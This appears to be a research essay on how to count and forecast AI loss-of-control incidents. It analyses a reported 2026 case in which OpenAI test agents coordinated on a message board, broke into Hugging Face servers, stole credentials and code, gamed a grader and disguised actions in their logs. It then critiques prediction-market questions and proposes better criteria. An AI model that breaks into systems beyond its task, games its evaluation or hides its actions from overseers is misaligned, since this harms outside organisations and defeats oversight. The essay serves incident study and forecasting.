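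OpenAI's records were much better for counting agents because the agents gave themselves names. At first, Wijk and colleagues weren't sure that each name belonged to one agent, but a fuller set of transcripts later let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. Names alone would have been less reliable, because on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

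The 41 workers are the closest equivalent to a botnet's infected hosts. A worker is a program that processes datasets in its own isolated environment. Several can share a machine, so the 41 workers may have run on fewer than 41 computers. The agents installed a small control script that fetched commands and reported back. Later reports from the script raised the confirmed number of affected workers.

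### Recruitment instead of copying

The agents' models stayed on OpenAI's computers, and the workers at Hugging Face only carried out commands. OpenAI's report describes no agent copying its model to another machine, so the attack apparently added infected hosts but no new copies of an AI system. Besides affecting the 41 workers, the agents took over a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and started their own programs on other groups of Hugging Face servers.

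The group of attackers still grew because agents that were already running joined it, which Crawley and Tanaka treat as population growth by recruitment. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours, 76 had. Growing from one agent to 53 takes 5.7 doublings, or one every 31 minutes. At the rate of the next three hours, a doubling would have taken almost six hours. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, after OpenAI had launched further batches, so the growth curve partly reflects OpenAI's test schedule.

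It is less clear whether 700 attacking agents should count as 700 active units. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But the agents had separate tasks and could turn work down, and one judged the activity malicious and did not take part. They look more like many units working together than one controller with subagents, although nobody has set a rule for counting units in such cases.

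At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI-assisted analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but they don't know which. The remaining agents carried on and, according to OpenAI's timeline, were downloading Hugging Face's private source code almost a day later. But activity on the board fell sharply, and the attackers depended on OpenAI to launch any replacements.

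They didn't pay for their computing power either. OpenAI supplied most of it, and the Modal customer paid for the sandbox. The OpenAI model that spent strangers' test Ethereum in June came slightly closer to covering its own costs, but those tokens had no value.

### What survived OpenAI's clean-up

Agents had been using the package service as a message board before the attack. On 4 July, their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI then discovered that somebody had gained administrator control. It took the service offline and had a rebuilt version, without the old messages, running by 6 July. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, less than 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents were leaving messages for one another again.

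This would be a fast recovery for a botnet, but it differed from a botnet's recovery because OpenAI itself launched the new agents. OpenAI's repairs also weren't meant to break up the group, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board.

Deleting the messages didn't remove the model's tendency to use these improvised boards. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during a period when agents were using them, and it later found that training had reinforced the behaviour. None of the measures of botnet persistence covers this case, in which newly started systems repeat what earlier ones did because they share the same training.

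Access also outlasted the agents that had obtained it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who counted only running agents would have missed the leftover keys.

Two later attempts to stop the agents were more successful. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of an alert on 19 July. It then removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

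By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later, OpenAI shut down one more version of the model that it had overlooked. OpenAI doesn't report that this version resisted or did any harm. The case shows that even a developer can miscount how many of its own systems are running.

### How transcripts reveal a goal

All the transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed include a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. This text is the main evidence for what the agents were trying to achieve, and some of their actions are hard to explain without it.

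To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to make flags without breaking into anything. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Instead, they kept looking for days for ways to cheat.

The agents had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. No such check existed, but much of the work on the board was an attempt to fool it. The agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter their own records and interfere with the grading. They also searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

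These attempts are good evidence of goal pursuit because the agents changed their methods but kept the same purpose. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One important coordinator seemed to give up on Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between it and the test's target software, but its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

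The tasks that agents discussed on the board are also evidence of their motives, and this evidence does not depend on the reasons agents gave. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Agents with an apparently impossible task evidently had more reason to look for another way to pass.

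The investigators disagree about the immediate goal of the break-in. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They had an AI model label the reasons, allowing more than one per agent, in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

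| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the AI model chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, which would have left no solution to steal. That supports the METR and Redwood reading. The two explanations overlap, however, since records of other runs could help with either purpose. Under both explanations, the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that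 the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### Limits of the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and had no time to check its labels for the 100 agents in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

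In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had disguised one action as another, so the record was not accurate. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and a more skilful disguise would have been harder to detect.

An investigator who has to assign each agent one main goal may also make its behaviour look more deliberate than it was. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no definite plan for how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They were looking for something interesting to share.

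The transcripts also came from a selected group, because OpenAI had searched for agents that used the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, but that rate may not hold for all agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them.

### Small infection counts and serious access

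The attack on Hugging Face was small by infection count. OpenAI's agents took over 41 workers, while Torpig had 182,800 infected hosts in ten days. But those 41 workers gave the agents a way to obtain credentials for much of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. The agents gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

A botnet that steals bank logins gets more of them by infecting more people's computers. But one server at a technology company may hold credentials for many other systems, so an attacker can do a lot of damage from very few machines. The agents also didn't need to infect computers for processing power, because OpenAI already provided it.

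On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a case with an even smaller count. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Those systems are infected hosts in the ordinary sense, and investigators could track their clean-up as they would with other malware. But investigators can't tell from the count whether any of the systems ran an AI model. An installed package could also keep running after the test that produced it had ended.

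The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. This is more useful for comparing models than a bare total because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. The unit still matters, since there were about 16 actions per 100 runs but only 8% of runs had any. These figures can't be used to estimate how often such actions happen outside the institute's tests.

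Investigators also need to avoid counting the same episode twice. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Another case may have involved no infected hosts. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline and tested five current models. The models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of 30 control sessions from which the researchers had removed the suspected cause. If the original agent got in the same way, it didn't have to install anything.

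The replication makes the reported cause more plausible, but only records from the time could establish what the original agent did.

The published figures for the Anthropic, UK and Medicare cases are not enough to establish whether any system copied itself or continued after somebody tried to stop it. The Anthropic and UK cases arose in tests, so the organisations running them presumably paid for the computing power. The Medicare figures don't show who paid, but nothing in them suggests that the agent earned its own money.

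### How long the incidents took to become public

The Hugging Face attack became public quickly, but the behaviour that led to it did not.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents begin leaving messages for one another | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | 5 August |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | From 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
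| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | In tests from April onwards | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September, to the government |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after it began, and OpenAI took ten days to acknowledge its part. OpenAI took 85 days to reveal the message boards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it first did so at a security conference. The Medicare case took 84 days to reach the government. These intervals alone don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much after.

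The date of discovery isn't always obvious either. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI had evidence of the behaviour two weeks before the break-in but did not recognise how serious the behaviour was.

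OpenAI's alert on 19 July also did not identify the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. The discovery date could be late May (the first sign of the behaviour), 27 June (the first security alert), 19 July (the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests) or 20 July (the first link to Hugging Face).

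OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but in June they received one and let the test continue.

Delays like these can make a correct forecast look wrong. A forecasting question that closed on 31 August would have resolved without counting the Medicare case, even though the access had happened ten weeks earlier.

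### Detailed logs that outsiders cannot check

Press reports alone are a weak basis for counting incidents. Wang and colleagues collected records of 253 AI agent incidents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked them against the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was headlined as an AI agent deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

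Developers' logs let investigators follow individual agents, read their reasoning and see which agents recruited which. Nobody could do this from the connections that infected computers made to a sinkhole. The counts are still incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but some agents had communicated elsewhere, and many transcripts had gaps.

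The investigators tested the records by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check is useful, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

OpenAI also chose the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It first provided about 285 transcripts, then an overlapping set of 1,196 after the researchers pointed out that their data were incomplete. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's cooperation and say that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* nevertheless called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that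 US transport safety investigators have after an accident.

The investigators learned much more than the public could have learned from OpenAI's announcements, but nobody can repeat their count without OpenAI's permission. By contrast, several groups counted Conficker infections for themselves. Their estimates differed by millions of computers, but other researchers could look for the causes of the differences.

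Hugging Face had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation, and some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken matched those Hugging Face had already revoked. The two companies could therefore confirm from separate records that they were looking at the same attack, but the figure of about 700 agents comes from OpenAI's logs alone.

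## What loss-of-control questions would need to observe

Forecasting sites already have questions about AI systems that escape or copy themselves, and some of them borrow their thresholds from malware. One of the most careful is Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, which has a deadline of 1 January 2030. Metaculus combines many people's predictions into one forecast. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a copy of the question's criteria. They require four things for a yes:

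- An AI system based on a large language model or similar copies itself onto at least 50 devices.
- At least one of the copies is running and has copied itself in turn.
- At least ten of the devices belong to a different owner from the rest.
- After its release, the system doesn't need a signal from a human operator to keep copying itself.

The second requirement excludes installations that never do anything, and the third excludes most laboratory tests. The Toronto worm, for example, set up about 20 copies per run, all on the researchers' own machines.

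The requirement about human control excludes a system that needs orders to continue, but not one that a person could stop at any time. Suppose a criminal releases an AI worm with a working off switch and lets it collect passwords. The criteria explicitly allow the system to send data back to a person, so the question could resolve yes while the criminal still had full control of the worm. Nobody controls the hypothetical four-server system, but it would not resolve the question yes because it falls short of the 50-device threshold.

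Questions about unauthorised access need only one compromised system. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* copies a Metaculus question with a 2033 deadline. Its background text mentions an AI-controlled botnet in a 2018 attack on the company TaskRabbit, but describes this as AI helping a human hacker. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) covers access outside an AI's designated environment. In November 2025, its 16 forecasters gave a median date of 20 November 2028 and a 25% chance that such access would happen before 8 April 2027.

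OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which seems to make the answer to both questions yes. But OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so a forecaster would learn little about loss of control from either answer.

How a question resolves can also depend on a single word. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is about a "deployed" AI system. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the attack might not count.

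Other questions measure harm. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage in 2026. It defines loss of control so broadly that an AI trading program could qualify by making a costly mistake that its developers didn't intend, even if they switched it off an hour later. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and has the same limitation. A system that paid for its own servers without causing harm on this scale would satisfy neither question.

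| What has to happen | Deadline | Forecast | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself onto 50 devices | Before 2030 | 82% (June 2026) | Infected devices |
| AI gains unauthorised access by itself | Before 2033 | 88% (April 2025) | One compromised system |
| Deployed AI enters restricted systems | End of 2045 | 60% (February 2026) | One compromised system |
| Loss of control costs over $100 million | End of 2026 | 21% (June 2026) | Financial damage |
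| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 75% (January 2025) | Deaths or financial damage |

The June 2026 figures come from AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. It also gives a 21% chance that a "rogue AI" will emerge before 2031. Manifold's question *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89% in July 2025. An earlier deadline should make an event less likely, so the two questions almost certainly define "rogue AI" differently. Manifold's definition would include a chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates.

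### Six observations that could replace an infection count

The thresholds in this table are proposed starting points, and a question writer could reasonably choose higher or lower numbers.

| Observation | Who has the data | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Continued operation after an attempt to stop it | Whoever made the attempt, hosting companies | 30 days |
| Unauthorised computing | Owners of the machines, cloud companies, model providers | 20,000 GPU-hours in 30 days |
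| Bills paid from its own income | Payment and hosting companies | All computing costs for 90 days |
| Generations of working copies | Hosting companies, owners of infected machines | Two |
| Recovery by a new method after a block | Whoever imposed the block, the system's new providers | Two separate blocks |
| One aim pursued without human instructions | Model provider, or investigators with the system's logs | 30 days |

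The most direct evidence of lost control is that somebody tried to stop a system and it kept running. The attempt needs a date and a record, and it must come from someone with power over something the system uses, such as a hosting company that closes its account. Requiring the system to keep running for at least 30 days after the attempt filters out oversights. In July 2026, OpenAI needed six days to find one version of a model that it thought it had already shut down, and a question without a minimum period could have counted that as a yes. The answer for the four-server system would be a false no, because nobody has noticed it and so nobody has tried to stop it.

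Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, which resolved no at the end of 2024, required something harder to establish, namely that an AI system had taken concrete steps to resist. A system that loses one account and continues under another has not necessarily resisted, because it may already have had the second account.

Unauthorised computing means GPU time that a machine's owner, or whoever pays for it, did not agree to provide. Twenty thousand GPU-hours in 30 days is about 28 GPUs running continuously. A criminal group could pass that threshold with stolen cloud accounts and produce a false yes. The four-server system uses 23,040 GPU-hours in the same period, but none are unauthorised because it rents them all.

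To test whether an AI system pays its bills from its own income, a question should exclude gifts and free credits but count stolen money, which covers them equally well. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* usefully excludes luck by rejecting activities such as gambling, where somebody could start many agents and report only the winner. But $10,000 would keep the four-server system running for just under three days at $4.50 per GPU-hour, so a question about self-support should compare income with costs. A profitable online shop that an AI agent runs for its owner would be a false yes, and an uncontrolled system on stolen servers would be a false no because it has no bills to pay.

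The 50-device question requires a live copy that has copied itself, so it already tests for two generations of working copies. This test would give a false yes if a company's software started extra copies of an agent when demand was high and those copies started more. It would give a false no for a system that never needs a fifth server, or for one that grows only by recruitment, which Crawley and Tanaka also count as growth.

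A system recovers by a new method if defenders remove something it needs and it restores the same function in a way it had not used before. For example, it might lose its payment account and start paying with cryptocurrency. Human operators do this regularly, as Lumma's did when they changed providers, so a botnet with a capable operator could produce a false positive. A system with enough spare accounts would produce a false negative because it would never need to change its method.

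To establish that a system has pursued one aim without instructions, investigators would have to show that its different actions over several weeks served the same end, and that a search found no messages from a person directing it. They would also have to decide whether the original task counts as an instruction. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent was "definitely rogue" in the sense that an ordinary task turned into something clearly unintended. People had set the task but had not told the agents to break into another company. Investigators could sensibly ignore the original task and count only later instructions. The test could still give a false positive if a person gave detailed orders at the start and then watched in silence, and it would give a false negative for a system that switched between several aims.

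### Hidden operators and forgotten programs

An AI worm could meet all six conditions even if the criminal who released it could still switch it off. The worm could survive a hosting company's attempt to stop it, steal computing power, earn money for its own servers, copy itself and change its methods. If the criminal never sent it a traceable message, investigators would also find no instructions.

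At the other extreme, a harmless program may keep running because everyone has forgotten it. For example, a former employee might have set up an AI agent to summarise news articles. The company closes the employee's account, but the agent runs on a different one and continues for months. It has kept running after an attempt to stop it, and nobody is giving it instructions, but an administrator who notices it can stop it in a minute.

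A question can exclude both cases by requiring that somebody tried and failed to stop the system and that nobody is directing it. To exclude the news agent, the question must also require that whoever tried to stop the system learned it was still running and still could not stop it. To exclude the criminal, it must require that investigators looked for an operator in records the system could not alter, such as a hosting company's logins and payments.

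Investigators can never prove that an AI system has no operator. A question that required proof would always resolve no, so the reasonable standard is that a serious search found no operator. The question could still wrongly resolve yes if an operator hides well.

How a system got loose should not affect whether it counts as uncontrolled, so the criteria should not require an "escape" from a developer. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* describes well-resourced people who say they intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents, some as a kind of performance art. Whoever released such a swarm would have chosen its first task, but the swarm could still become uncontrolled if that person lost the ability to stop it.

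The Rogue Replication Timeline, a scenario based on *AI 2027*, forecasts how many "rogue AIs" there will be. Such a count is informative only if every AI in it is actually uncontrolled, so anyone resolving a question should first determine whether the AIs are uncontrolled, then assess the scale.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, combines the two in one scale, which grades loss-of-control risk from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It put the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents of 2026 at Level 2 because they had reached real systems and several warning signs pointed to the same behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition. The scale is a reasonable way to warn policymakers, but a forecaster who read only "Level 2" would not know whether anyone had tried to stop the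 agents, or whether the attempt had worked.

### What the reporting laws would reveal

A legal duty to report incidents sounds like an ideal resolution source. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds:

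- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

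The law does not define "loss of control". It also does not require a report on a system that nobody can stop but that has hurt no one, unless the system deceived its developer or caused enormous damage. The four-server system could therefore get wide news coverage without anyone having to report it under the law.

The Hugging Face attack has already been a test case for the definition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. LawAI, which studies AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered mandatory disclosure under existing state laws. The deception clause is the most plausible basis for requiring a report, since some agents disguised their actions, but someone would still have to show that the deception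 materially increased a catastrophic risk.

Even a reportable incident might not become public in a usable form. A company has 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information. That report could help settle a question about how many incidents the state reviewed, but probably not one about a particular system, because readers could not identify individual incidents.

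In some cases, the duty to report also falls on the wrong companies. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the law only encourages them to report incidents with smaller models. A hosting company has no duty to report unless it also trains such a model. The developer of a downloaded open-weight model may not know that a copy is running on four rented servers.

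Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a system that rents its servers and doesn't break into any others.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, to state officials rather than the public. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. LawAI points out that the three states define "critical safety incident" differently, so a question should specify the law it relies on.

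The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a forecaster needs. Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying its own parameters out of its developer's systems. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign. The code does not require companies to publish these reports, so a forecaster might never learn that one exists.

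Duties to publish can also lead to disputes. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments that cover loss of control but had not done so when it released its latest models. A question that relied on such an assessment could resolve no because the document was missing.

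### Investigators, databases and cloud companies

Reports by outside investigators contain far more detail than the laws would make public, but their scope may not match the question. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out both the weeks in May when OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another and the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July. IST notes that METR had stressed that its review would be brief and would answer specific questions, not establish every cause.

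A company's search of its own records can be more complete. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the systems of outside organisations. IST reports both figures, so readers can see how large the search was, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it missed any cases.

This problem is clearest in questions that depend entirely on a company's statement, because their forecasts combine the chance of the event with the chance that the company finds out and admits it. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* requires one of four developers to disclose that it believes a cyberattacker stole a model's parameters. It stood at 41% in May 2026. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* is about whether the Hugging Face attackers took any OpenAI parameters, and 14 forecasters gave it 7% in September.

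The Manifold question *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* would have resolved yes if Amodei or one of three AI companies had publicly claimed that models could "replicate and survive in the wild". A company could make that claim after a good test result, even if no system were loose.

Outsiders sometimes find evidence on their own. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts were public, so nobody needed OpenAI's permission to count them. But a name in a post is weak evidence of where an agent came from, and nobody can tell from the posts alone whether anyone could stop the agent.

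Incident databases are convenient, but they can misdate an incident or list it twice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it with AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) are separate entries for the same attack. The second dates the break-in to 22 July, nine days after it had ended. Anyone using that entry to resolve a question with a deadline of 15 July would get the wrong answer, and a count of incidents might include the attack twice.

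Joint findings by cloud and payment companies would be the best evidence about a system that rents its servers. *On the loose* suggests that a swarm could spread over dozens of cloud providers, each of which would see only its own customer. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs all of them and each organisation's controls have limited reach. If two companies matched their records and found that the same system had moved from one to the other, outsiders would have better evidence than either company's word alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this on a small scale when they compared stolen credentials. But none of the laws described here requires hosting companies to pool their records, so a question should allow such a finding as evidence but not require it.

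A question can also name people to judge the evidence. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that otherwise have no resolution source. The council's judgement would be subjective, but less arbitrary than waiting for a document that no law requires anyone to publish. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) closed to forecasts in June 2023 and was still unresolved two years later.

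### The 10,000-computer question, rewritten

The naive question was "Will an AI system infect 10,000 computers before 2028?" This version keeps the deadline and replaces the rest.

> **Will an AI system keep operating for 30 days after a failed attempt to stop it, with no person directing it, before 1 January 2028?** A general-purpose AI model, such as a language model, must choose the system's actions while it runs, so malware that an AI system wrote counts only if a model still directs it. A person or organisation with power over a server, account, login or source of money that the system used must have taken a dated action to stop it. The system, or a unit it had added, must still have been acting 30 days later, and during that time whoever made the attempt must have known that it was still running and been unable to stop it. Investigators with access to login, payment or message records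 must have looked for anyone who gave the system instructions after the attempt, or who could have stopped it, and found nobody. Instructions from before the attempt do not count as direction, and neither does the system sending money or data to a person. At least one machine on which the system ran during the 30 days must have been outside the control of the people who created, tested or studied it. The evidence must come from a public report by a government body, by outside investigators with access to the relevant records, or by two companies that each checked their own records. Three judges, named before the question opens, decide by majority whether the report makes it more likely than not that the system met every condition. The 30 days must end before 1 January 2028, but reports and corrections count if they appear by 31 December 2028. If no report has satisfied the judges by then,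 the question resolves no, and later discoveries do not change the answer. After a yes, the judges also grade the system by its largest number of active units at one time, as small (under 10), medium (10 to 99) or large (100 or more). Units count separately if each could keep choosing its own actions after the others had stopped. If nobody can count the units, the judges use total GPU-hours over the 30 days, with limits of 50,000 and 500,000.

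The GPU-hour limits are roughly what 10 and 100 eight-GPU servers would use in a month. They include both rented and stolen GPU time, because a system's size does not depend on whether the GPUs' owners agreed to supply them.

The extra year for evidence is needed because some of the 2026 incidents became public slowly. The message boards and the Medicare access each stayed undisclosed for about 12 weeks. Details also change after the first announcement. The AI Incident Database lists a Reuters report from 28 July that added a Modal Labs customer to the victims, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack. A year would still have been too short to catch an operation like PurpleUrchin. A longer window would catch more cases, but forecasters would have to wait longer for their scores.

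Without a rule, people disagree about whether the deadline applies to the incident or to its documentation. Manifold's $100 million question requires public documentation by 31 December 2026, but a user who asked about incidents uncovered later was told that any incident in 2026 counts. If a company reported a November loss the following February, the question could therefore resolve either way.

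Each definition added to the criteria gives forecasters another way to predict events correctly but still get the question wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction markets have a slang term for people who lose good bets on technicalities. The judges are there partly to limit such losses, but they can't ignore a condition just because it gives an awkward answer.

### Testing both versions

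Torpig and Conficker were not AI systems, so both questions would strictly resolve no. The table is filled in as if an AI model had run both botnets.

| Case | Uncontrolled? | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig in January 2009 | No | Yes | No |
| Conficker after its authors abandoned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Hugging Face attack | No | No | No |
| The Toronto worm experiment | No | No | No |
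| The four-server system, unnoticed | Yes | No | No |
| The four-server system after a failed attempt to stop it | Yes | No | Yes |

The old question gives the right answer in three of the six cases, and the new one does in five. Six hand-picked examples can't measure accuracy, but they show where the two versions differ.

Torpig was far above the old threshold, but the new question resolves no because criminals were still directing it. The new question resolves yes for the abandoned Conficker, although the judges might hesitate because its creators could have kept the signing key that would let them send it new programs.

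The old question resolves correctly for the Hugging Face attack only because the count was low. If the agents had taken control of 10,000 of Hugging Face's workers instead of 41, the old question would have resolved yes, although OpenAI could have stopped the agents just as easily. The new question resolves no at either size. The Toronto experiment also falls below the old threshold because its network had only 33 hosts. Its researchers once failed to stop an agent that they had missed, but the new question would exclude even that run because they owned every machine.

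As an example of the last row, suppose a hosting company works out that no human is behind the account with two servers, closes it and warns other companies. The remaining units move to a provider that nobody has identified. Investigators can see payments leaving the system's known cryptocurrency wallet, so they know the system is still active, but they can't find its servers. If this continues for 30 days and a search of the records reveals no operator, the new question resolves yes with a grade of "small". The old question stays at no because the system has infected nothing.

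The remaining error is the unnoticed system. No change of wording can fix it, since a question can't resolve on evidence that nobody has. A low forecast on the new question is therefore not the same as a low probability that an uncontrolled system exists. Suppose that, if one exists, there is a 40% chance that somebody notices and tries to stop it, a 50% chance that it survives for 30 days, a 60% chance that investigators can rule out an operator and a 50% chance that they publish in time. If each of these chances assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of a yes is

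0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06.

A forecaster who gives such a system a 10% chance of existing should then give the question only 0.6%. The inputs are invented, but with any plausible numbers the question's probability will be well below the probability that the system will exist.

Forecasters could also ask easier questions to get earlier evidence. For example, they could ask whether a hosting company will announce that it closed a paying customer's account because it believed no person was running it. Such an announcement would show that these customers exist and that at least one company can recognise them, though it would not establish loss of control.

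Capability tests are another option. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares people who are sceptical of AI risk with people who are worried about it. One of their strongest near-term disagreements was over whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would, and the worried group would be less worried if there were no such finding.

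Capability questions need to be worded as carefully as any others. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had an estimate of 13 May 2026, from only three forecasters. Whether that date was about right depends on what "capable" means. Palisade's replication chain would count only if success against deliberately easy targets is enough.
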